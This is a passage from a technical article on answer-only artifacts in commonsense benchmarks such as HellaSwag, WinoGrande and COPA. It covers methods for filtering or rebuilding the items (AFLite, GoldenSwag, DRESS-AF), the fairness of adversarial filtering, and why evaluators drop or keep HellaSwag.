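Kavumba and colleagues did not change COPA's test items, so their repair affects what a model learns in fine-tuning but not what the standard test measures. A pretrained model scored on that test can still use the old clues. Testing on the 1,000 balanced items instead would avoid this, at least for clues in the options alone.

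HellaSwag would be difficult to repair this way. Every distractor would need a context in which it was the best of the four endings, but phrases like "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" don't make sense in any context.

In 2018, Rishi Sharma and colleagues, including one of the original creators of the Story Cloze test, collected new stories and endings for it. They used a crowdsourcing procedure designed to reduce the differences in style between right and wrong endings. The best system on the original test did markedly worse on the new one. This approach addresses the cause that Schwartz and colleagues had identified, the writing task, but it does not balance the options exactly, as mirrored pairs do.

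### Deleting items with AFLite

WinoGrande combined paired questions with filtering. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in pairs, for 40 cents a pair. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article, which kept the workers from repeating topics. Three other workers checked each question. The researchers kept the 53,000 questions that most of these workers answered correctly, that had one clearly better option, and that nobody could answer just from the words around the gap.

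They then applied AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Unlike SWAG's filter, AFLite deletes whole items, and it fine-tunes a large model only once:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those questions.
2. Use this RoBERTa to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the gold answer from the embedding, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions. Each classifier then predicts the answers to all the questions it did not train on.
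4. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
6. Return to step 3 with the questions that are left. Stop when fewer than 500 questions reach the threshold or fewer than 10,000 remain.

Suppose 50 of the 64 classifiers did not train on a question, and 42 of those 50 predicted its answer correctly. The question's score is 42/50, or 0.84, so AFLite may delete it. The classifiers are linear, so they only multiply each number in the embedding by a weight and add up the results. If a rule this simple can answer questions it was not trained on, the embedding must contain a pattern that recurs across the dataset.

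In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras and colleagues explain what the procedure approximates. Ideally, one would look for the subset S, of at least some minimum size, on which classifiers do worst when tested on items they have not seen. Nobody can try every subset. But the expected accuracy on a subset is the average of its items' predictability scores:

expected accuracy on S = (1/|S|) × Σᵢ score(i)

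Deleting the items with the highest scores therefore lowers the average immediately. The scores must be recalculated after each deletion because the classifiers then have different training data.

AFLite reduced WinoGrande to 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the original set. To check the effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the embeddings of questions whose answer was the first option with those of questions whose answer was the second. Along the embeddings' main direction of variation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups fell from 2.53 to 0.12. Deleting questions at random lowered it only to 2.51, and a filter based on individual words only to 2.42.

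In one of the deleted pairs, a monkey enjoys playing with balls but has no interest in blocks because he finds "them" exciting (in one question) or dull (in the other). Matching the positive word with the toys he enjoys gives the answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues count this as an artifact because many questions had the same structure. But a person would solve the question in much the same way, since animals play with what excites them. AFLite can detect that a pattern is common and easy to use, but not whether using it bypasses commonsense reasoning.

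### What AFLite achieved and what it cost

The best model on the finished WinoGrande test, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, scored 79.1%, while a majority vote of three people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa scored 50.0%, exactly chance, when it was trained and tested on only the words near the gap. After training on an older set of similar pronoun questions, RoBERTa scored 83.1% on the original Winograd questions but only 58.9% on WinoGrande.

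Le Bras and colleagues later filtered existing datasets, including SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another:

| SNLI validation accuracy | Before filtering | After filtering with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with both sentences | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa with the hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Filtering also cut the training data from 550,000 items to 92,000, but this was not the main reason for the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random set of the same size. Repeated filtering mattered more. When the researchers deleted the easiest items in one step with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1%, almost ten points higher than after the full procedure. The hypotheses still contained some clues, as 48.5% is well above the one in three expected from guessing.

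One drawback of using AFLite on WinoGrande was that it often deleted only one question of a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half. Without its twin, a question is no longer guaranteed to be free of clues in the options. Gopher's answer-only score on WinoGrande was still close to chance, probably because a name or a noun provides so few clues.

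AFLite also seems to have removed useful examples. BERT and RoBERTa scored at chance on WinoGrande after training on the 9,248 questions that AFLite kept. RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions that included deleted ones. If the deleted questions had contained only misleading clues, they should not have helped so much on the filtered test. They may have taught the model how to do the task, although the chance scores could also come from technical problems with fine-tuning on the difficult questions that remained.

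Filtering made WinoGrande harder for the models of 2019, but better models soon scored well on it, as they did on SWAG. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports 91.2% for a system called UNICORN, but does not treat the score as a sign of much progress in common sense. It also objects that many of the filtered questions do not meet the original rules for Winograd questions. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4 given only a few worked examples.

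### Deleting most of HellaSwag

Chizhov and colleagues used a wider range of criteria to make GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag's validation items. They combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels with the lengths of the endings and the results of ten models tested without the prompt. The table lists the stages in order. Many items had several faults, so the number removed at each stage depends on which items earlier stages had already removed.

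| Reason for removal | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | 6 | 10,036 |
| Ungrammatical or nonsensical context | 4,064 | 5,972 |
| Ungrammatical or nonsensical gold answer | 191 | 5,781 |
| Ungrammatical distractor | 1,975 | 3,806 |
| Claude preferred another option to the gold answer | 89 | 3,717 |
| All options nonsensical | 23 | 3,694 |
| Several correct options | 583 | 3,111 |
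| Shortest option more than 30% shorter than the longest | 96 | 3,015 |
| Difference of 15% to 30%, with the gold answer longest | 414 | 2,601 |
| At least seven of the ten models right without the prompt | 1,076 | 1,525 |

GoldenSwag does not remove items for having nonsensical distractors unless every option is nonsensical. Claude found at least one nonsensical distractor in 84.5% of the items, so removing them all would have left very little of the dataset. GoldenSwag therefore relies on its last filtering stage to remove items whose distractors are absurd enough to reveal the answer.

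On GoldenSwag, the smaller models scored lower than on HellaSwag and the two 32-billion-parameter models scored higher. Without the prompt, the smaller models scored below 25%. Those low scores are weak evidence that the clues are gone, because the deleted items were chosen partly from the same models' results. A different model might still find clues, as GPT-5.6 did in the Ukrainian judges' exam after Ovcharov had filtered the exam with Claude Haiku.

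A score below chance can also mean that the remaining endings are misleading, and the length filter may contribute to this. Where the lengths differ by 15% to 30%, Chizhov and colleagues deleted the items whose gold answer was the longest ending, so the longest ending is wrong in every such item that remains. A model that prefers long endings will tend to miss these items, while a classifier trained on them could learn to rule out the longest ending and guess among the other three. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that deleting items can create new artifacts in this way.

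The filter also changed the test's content, since 1,498 of the 1,525 remaining items come from WikiHow. It kept 22% of HellaSwag's WikiHow validation items but less than 1% of the ActivityNet items (27 of 3,243). Chizhov and colleagues first took this as further proof that the ActivityNet items were bad. The 2026 revision of their paper acknowledges that such filtering removes most of the ActivityNet part of the dataset.

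Much of the loss depends on Claude's judgments. Claude labeled 95.7% of the ActivityNet contexts ungrammatical, whereas Gemini later found language errors in 46.1%. Many of these contexts stop mid-sentence, which is part of HellaSwag's format. Claude was instructed to accept this but may have marked some of them down anyway. With Gemini's labels, far more ActivityNet items would have passed the second stage.

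A smaller test is also less precise. For a model that scores 80%, sampling error is about ±0.8 percentage points on the full validation set and ±2 points on GoldenSwag, so models of similar ability are harder to tell apart on GoldenSwag.

### Borrowing distractors from other items

Deleting items doesn't improve the remaining distractors. In *PERCOR*, Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues (2025) propose replacing distractors with the gold answers of other items. People wrote all of these endings, so signs of machine writing can't reveal the right one. They developed the method for PerCoR, a set of 106,000 Persian items made by splitting paragraphs from more than 40 websites at a conjunction.

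Their method, DRESS-AF, looks for borrowed endings that resemble the item they are to join. It computes embeddings for context i (xᵢ), its gold answer (yᵢ) and the two joined together (zᵢ). Every other gold answer yⱼ then gets a score:

s = α cos(xᵢ, yⱼ) + β cos(yᵢ, yⱼ) + (1 − α − β) cos(zᵢ, yⱼ)

The cosine of two embeddings is a measure of similarity, with 1 as its maximum. The numbers α and β determine how much each comparison counts, and the method chooses them as follows:

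1. Choose values for α and β and rank the candidate endings for each item in a development set.
2. Pick three distractors at random from the top of each ranking. For PerCoR, this meant the top 20.
3. Measure GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the resulting questions.
4. Try 30 pairs of values, the first ten at random and the rest with a search program that learns from the earlier results. Keep the pair that gave the lowest accuracy.

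This requires no text generation and no retraining, although it does need a large collection of items to borrow from.

Alikhani and colleagues also rebuilt HellaSwag's validation set in two versions, keeping the contexts and gold answers. For the harder version, they drew the distractors from the ten highest-ranked candidates. For the milder one, they skipped the top three and drew from the next 20. They tested people on 200 items from each version.

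| Version of HellaSwag | People | GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | not lowered |
| Milder rebuilt version | 89.5% | 5 to 7 points lower than on the original |
| Harder rebuilt version | 83% | 14 to 16 points lower than on the original |

They conclude that the models had been using flaws in the machine-written distractors that people did not rely on. The milder version is the best evidence for this, since the models lost several points and people lost almost nothing. But the borrowed endings may also be closer in subject to the context than GPT's were, which would make the questions harder for models even if style had never helped them. Scoring the rebuilt items without their contexts would separate the two explanations.

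People score seven points lower on the harder version, which is about twice the difference sampling error would typically produce, so the drop is probably real. Some borrowed endings may be good answers. Advice from one WikiHow article could easily fit another on a similar subject, and DRESS-AF, like the filters for SWAG and HellaSwag, does not check that a distractor is wrong. Alikhani and colleagues accept that people may need to remove ambiguous items afterwards.

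Borrowing could introduce new clues. In an ActivityNet item whose context ends in "He", an ending that begins with "are running" can be ruled out by grammar alone. If β is large, the three distractors all resemble the gold answer but not necessarily each other. A model that sees all four options together could then pick the one most similar to the rest. Likelihood scoring would not reveal this clue, so a rebuilt dataset also needs a choices-only test.

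### Writing new items

Researchers can also start again with new questions. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) extends the format with 11,200 items in English and Chinese, made by changing questions in seven ways, such as rewording them. It tested 41 language models and found that none handled the changes reliably. Such tests show whether a model that might be matching surface patterns still answers correctly when the question changes. But rewording a question does not remove a clue from its options, so the new items need the same checks as the old ones.

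For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 300 researchers from 65 countries wrote questions about everyday physical tasks in over 100 languages. Many of the questions involve local foods and customs. Each question has two possible solutions, and because people wrote both, the options can't differ in the way that human and machine text do.

Options written by people can also contain artifacts, as Story Cloze and SNLI had already shown. On *Global PIQA*, for example, Gemma 3 12B was more accurate when a wrong solution contained language errors. Writing by hand also takes so much work that *Global PIQA* has only about 100 questions per language, compared with more than 10,000 in HellaSwag's validation set.

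### The fairness of filtering against a model

Any method that uses a model to find hard items may put that model at a disadvantage, as Phang and colleagues' rankings showed for AFLite. They found a similar effect in Adversarial NLI, an entailment dataset whose items people wrote to make a particular model fail. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-Large, most models scored at chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. Its score therefore reflects how the items were chosen more than its ability.

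The other part of the objection, which Bowman and Dahl also raised, is that filtering discards good questions because they are easy. The SNLI results are consistent with this, since human accuracy fell by ten points after filtering, so the deleted items must have been clearer than average. Phang and colleagues also found that annotators agreed strongly on the items that AFLite deleted in its first round. Le Bras and colleagues concede that their method may remove "genuinely easy examples" and suggest that future filters take human accuracy into account.

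"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" defends filtering mainly with results from other tests. If AFLite removed artifacts, a model trained on the filtered data should do better on datasets that lack those artifacts. The paper compares RoBERTa trained on all of SNLI with RoBERTa trained on the third of it that survived a milder filter, testing both on HANS, a dataset designed to defeat simple rules based on shared words. Training on the filtered data raised accuracy on the three types of HANS item from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3%, and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Training on a random third of SNLI gave much lower scores than either. On two other test sets the differences were small and mixed, so the benefit seems to be largest where a test directly targets shallow rules.

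These results support filtering as a way to choose training data, but they do not show that a filtered test ranks models fairly. The SNLI results are more relevant to fairness, because weak filters also made that dataset harder for strong models. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 78.9% when the filter was ESIM with GloVe, a much older model. The two models must have found many of the same items easy, so the filter was not just selecting for one model's peculiar mistakes. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa was the filter and still beat BERT by 14 points.

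Phang and colleagues do not reject filtering either. They point out that some of the instability in the rankings is expected when all models score between 35% and 45%, because a few items can then change the order. Items on which people disagree can also be useful if the evaluator compares a model's answers with the full range of human answers rather than a single gold label. They suggest filtering with several different models at once, which would spread the penalty across those models but take more computation and still favour disputed items. They most firmly recommend testing many models and never judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model used to filter it.

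DRESS-AF is less prone to this kind of unfairness. GPT-4o-mini influences only two numbers, α and β, which apply to the whole dataset, so the method can't search for the particular endings that GPT-4o-mini gets wrong. Gemma 3 27B wasn't used to choose those numbers, yet its scores on the rebuilt HellaSwag fell by about as much as GPT-4o-mini's.

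## Why some evaluators drop HellaSwag and others keep it

Evaluators may drop a benchmark because of artifacts, contamination, or *saturation*, when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Saturation can happen even if every question is sound, and a test full of artifacts may still separate weak models from strong ones.

### From 47% to human level

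HellaSwag scores rose quickly after 2019, although the evaluators used different methods and the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Result published | Accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 2019 | 47.3% | fine-tuned on HellaSwag |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 2021 | 77.2% | mean log-probability |
| Gopher, 280 billion parameters | 2021 | 79.1% | mean log-probability |
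| UNICORN, 11 billion parameters | 2021 | more than 89% | trained on six commonsense datasets, including HellaSwag |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2025 | 87% | mean log-probability |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2025 | 92% | shown all four endings |

A score of 92% is above the 90% human accuracy that Alikhani and colleagues give, but below the 95.6% in the HellaSwag paper.

In 2019, Zellers and colleagues estimated that reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take a billion hours of pretraining, or more than 100,000 years, on one RTX 2080 Ti, a fast graphics card of the day. They compared the accuracy of existing models with the time each would have taken to pretrain on that card. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the hours, so each equal gain required multiplying the hours by the same factor. They got the estimate by extending this line to human accuracy.

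They also had reason to expect slow progress, because people rarely write down what everyone knows, a problem called *reporting bias*. One of HellaSwag's wrong endings advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. Few texts explain why that is a bad idea, so a model might need a vast number of examples to learn it.

Models reached human level within about five years, but this does not refute the forecast, which Zellers and colleagues called rough and which assumed no improvement in algorithms or hardware. A billion hours on the card is also not far above the computation used to train some recent models. At the card's peak speed of about 13 trillion operations per second, it comes to at most about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, evaluates existing models trained with up to 10²⁵.

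Li and colleagues later extrapolated from Gopher and five smaller models and forecast that human-level accuracy on HellaSwag would take at least 1.4 trillion parameters. This was clearly too pessimistic, since Qwen 2.5 32B scored 92% with less than a fortieth as many. The extrapolation varied only model size, while later developers also changed the training.

### What Hugging Face objected to

The best-known decision to drop HellaSwag came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The first version of its Open LLM Leaderboard included HellaSwag. The leaderboard tested more than 7,500 models in about a year, and about 300,000 people used it each month. In 2024, the company launched a second version with an entirely new set of tests and explained why in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

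| Problem with the old tests | Tests named as examples |
|---|---|
| Models had reached the human baseline | HellaSwag, MMLU, ARC |
| Some models had probably trained on test data or similar data | GSM8K, TruthfulQA |
| Tests contained errors | MMLU, GSM8K |

The announcement gives saturation as the reason for dropping HellaSwag. It does not mention that models can answer HellaSwag questions without the context, or the language errors that Surge AI had described in 2022.

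Hugging Face replaced MMLU with a harder, corrected version but did not add a new sentence-completion test. The new tests cover expert knowledge, competition mathematics, instruction following, long puzzles such as murder mysteries, and a mix of difficult tasks.

Leaderboards exist to rank the best models, so saturation is a good reason for them to drop a test. HellaSwag's validation set is large, so sampling error is only about ±0.4 percentage points for a model scoring 95%. But many of the questions such a model gets wrong may have illogical gold answers or several correct options. A one-point lead near the top may therefore mean only that one model matches doubtful gold answers more often.

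### Objections to what HellaSwag measures

In April 2025, Chizhov and colleagues wrote that HellaSwag "should not be used for evaluation in its current state" because of its language errors, its ambiguous items and the large share of predictions that stayed the same when the question was removed. They worried that developers, who choose training data and methods partly by benchmark scores, might pass over changes that would improve a model's common sense if the scores measure something else.

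Li and colleagues found the same weakness in HellaSwag but still used it throughout their study. They showed that Gopher could score 57% without the contexts, and proposed a different way of reporting the results. It is hard to find a published case of an evaluator excluding SWAG or HellaSwag specifically because a language model could pick the answers without the context.

Chizhov and colleagues softened their position in the 2026 revision, granting that HellaSwag may still provide a useful engineering signal. This is compatible with their criticism, because a falling score can be a sign that a training run has gone wrong even if a high score does not show that the model has common sense. They also note that the reports on GPT-4, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 all include HellaSwag.

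Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still describes HellaSwag on its website as a "staple probe of commonsense reasoning" that resists shallow heuristics by construction. That was a fair description of how the test held up against the models of 2019, but it does not fit the scores later models get when they see only the answer choices.

### Why developers still use it

HellaSwag is convenient because it is large, and likelihood scoring takes little compute and works even for models that can't yet follow instructions. Chizhov and colleagues point out that many newer tests are too difficult for small models or have a format that doesn't suit them.

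Likelihood scoring also requires no instruction, so evaluators don't have to choose how to word one. Chizhov and colleagues cite an experiment in which an OLMo model's HellaSwag score ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the instruction prompt.

Convenience would matter little if the scores were useless for making decisions. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how useful the scores are. A developer choosing between two collections of training text can train a small model on each, then use the collection that produced the better small model to train the large one. This works only if the small models rank in the same order as large models would.

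They define a benchmark's *signal* as the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the mean score. *Noise* is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the mean. Suppose the models score between 38% and 46%, and a typical model's score varies by 0.5 points between checkpoints. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about 8/0.5, or 16. (These numbers are invented.)

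The main experiment used models trained on 25 different collections of text, which gives 300 pairs. It measured how often the two models in a pair ranked in the same order at 150 million parameters as at 1 billion. Guessing would be right half the time. The table compares scoring the tests by accuracy and by *bits per byte*.

| Test | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Pairs ranked correctly, accuracy | Pairs ranked correctly, bits per byte |
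|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

HellaSwag accuracy is a mediocre guide at this size and puts about 77 of the 300 pairs in the wrong order. The scores are steady from one checkpoint to the next, but different models' scores are very close together. Using bits per byte instead puts only about 14 pairs in the wrong order, the best result in the table.

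Bits per byte measures how well the model predicts the gold answer:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(y⁺ | x) / B

Here x is the context, y⁺ is the gold answer and B is its length in bytes. Lower values are better. Bits per byte is more sensitive than accuracy for small models because it changes whenever the gold answer's probability changes, while accuracy changes only when a different ending scores highest.

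The formula doesn't use the distractors, so GPT's clumsy endings and second correct options can't affect the result. The best evidence for keeping HellaSwag in small experiments therefore only supports keeping its contexts and gold answers, which people wrote. But the formula measures only how well a model predicts video captions and WikiHow advice, so a training set with more how-to articles might score better for that reason alone.

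A consistent ranking also doesn't establish construct validity. Heineman and colleagues tested whether small models' results predict large models' results on the same benchmark, not whether those results reflect common sense. If larger models get steadily better at exploiting an artifact, the benchmark can have a high signal-to-noise ratio because of it. Heineman and colleagues did find that half of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, and they suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of poor questions. But HellaSwag has a reasonably good ratio despite its poor questions.

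*Olmo 3* applies this approach to a whole set of benchmarks. Its developers use bits per byte for models with fewer than about a billion parameters and the tests' ordinary scores for larger ones. They note that some benchmarks are too hard for small models to score above chance, while others saturate near the rate of labelling errors, so a test's usefulness depends on model size. They also removed BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because of noise, which is a separate problem from artifacts, saturation and contamination. Models in training kept switching between favouring the more common answer and favouring the other.

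Researchers also use HellaSwag to check whether a change to a model has damaged its other abilities. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), an intervention meant to stop models from repeating themselves changed the HellaSwag scores of four Gemma models by less than one percentage point. The check used only 500 questions, which left an uncertainty of about five or six points either way, so it could have missed a moderate loss. It could also miss damage to a model's use of context if the model still recognised sensible endings.

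Some evaluators keep HellaSwag because it is familiar. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) includes it among 37 datasets, in a selection that started from a list of commonly used ones. The paper uses the validation questions because HellaSwag's creators withheld the test answers to prevent contamination. Withholding them gives little protection, since most evaluators use the public validation set instead.

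### Reporting the gap

Evaluators who keep HellaSwag can make its scores more informative by testing each model twice, with and without the contexts. Li and colleagues recommend this for scores based on the mean log-probability, and argue that commonsense reasoning should be judged by the difference between the two accuracies. They note that the papers introducing GPT-3 and Gopher did not make this comparison. The extra runs are short because they omit the context.

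A high answer-only score limits how large the gap can be, but the leaderboard's second version suggests a way to correct for this. Hugging Face rescales each multiple-choice score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 100. Using the answer-only score in place of chance gives

rescaled gap = (full score − answer-only score) / (100% − answer-only score)

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

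| Model | With the context | Answer only | Gap in points | Rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 46% | 37% | 9 | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% | 15 | 28% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 70% | 52% | 18 | 38% |
| Gopher | 79.1% | 57.0% | 22.1 | 51% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | 65% | 22 | 63% |

OLMo 2 32B scored eight points higher than Gopher with the contexts, but the gap between its scores with and without them is the same size as Gopher's. Judged by this gap alone, models would seem to have made no progress between 2021 and 2025. The rescaled gap grew from 51% to 63% because OLMo had fewer points left to gain. Readers can calculate either figure if an evaluator publishes the scores with and without contexts.

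The gap can also understate a model's ability, because using everyday knowledge to reject an absurd ending raises the model's answer-only score and so shrinks its gap. Memorised gold answers also shrink the gap, since a model can recognise them with or without the context. The gap is therefore less likely than the full score to exaggerate a contaminated model's ability.

A model can also have a large gap because it handles the answer-only test badly. When Chizhov and colleagues showed OLMo 2 32B all four endings, it scored 86% with the context and 50% without it. That gap was 36 points, compared with 22 under likelihood scoring. Gaps are therefore comparable only between models tested the same way.
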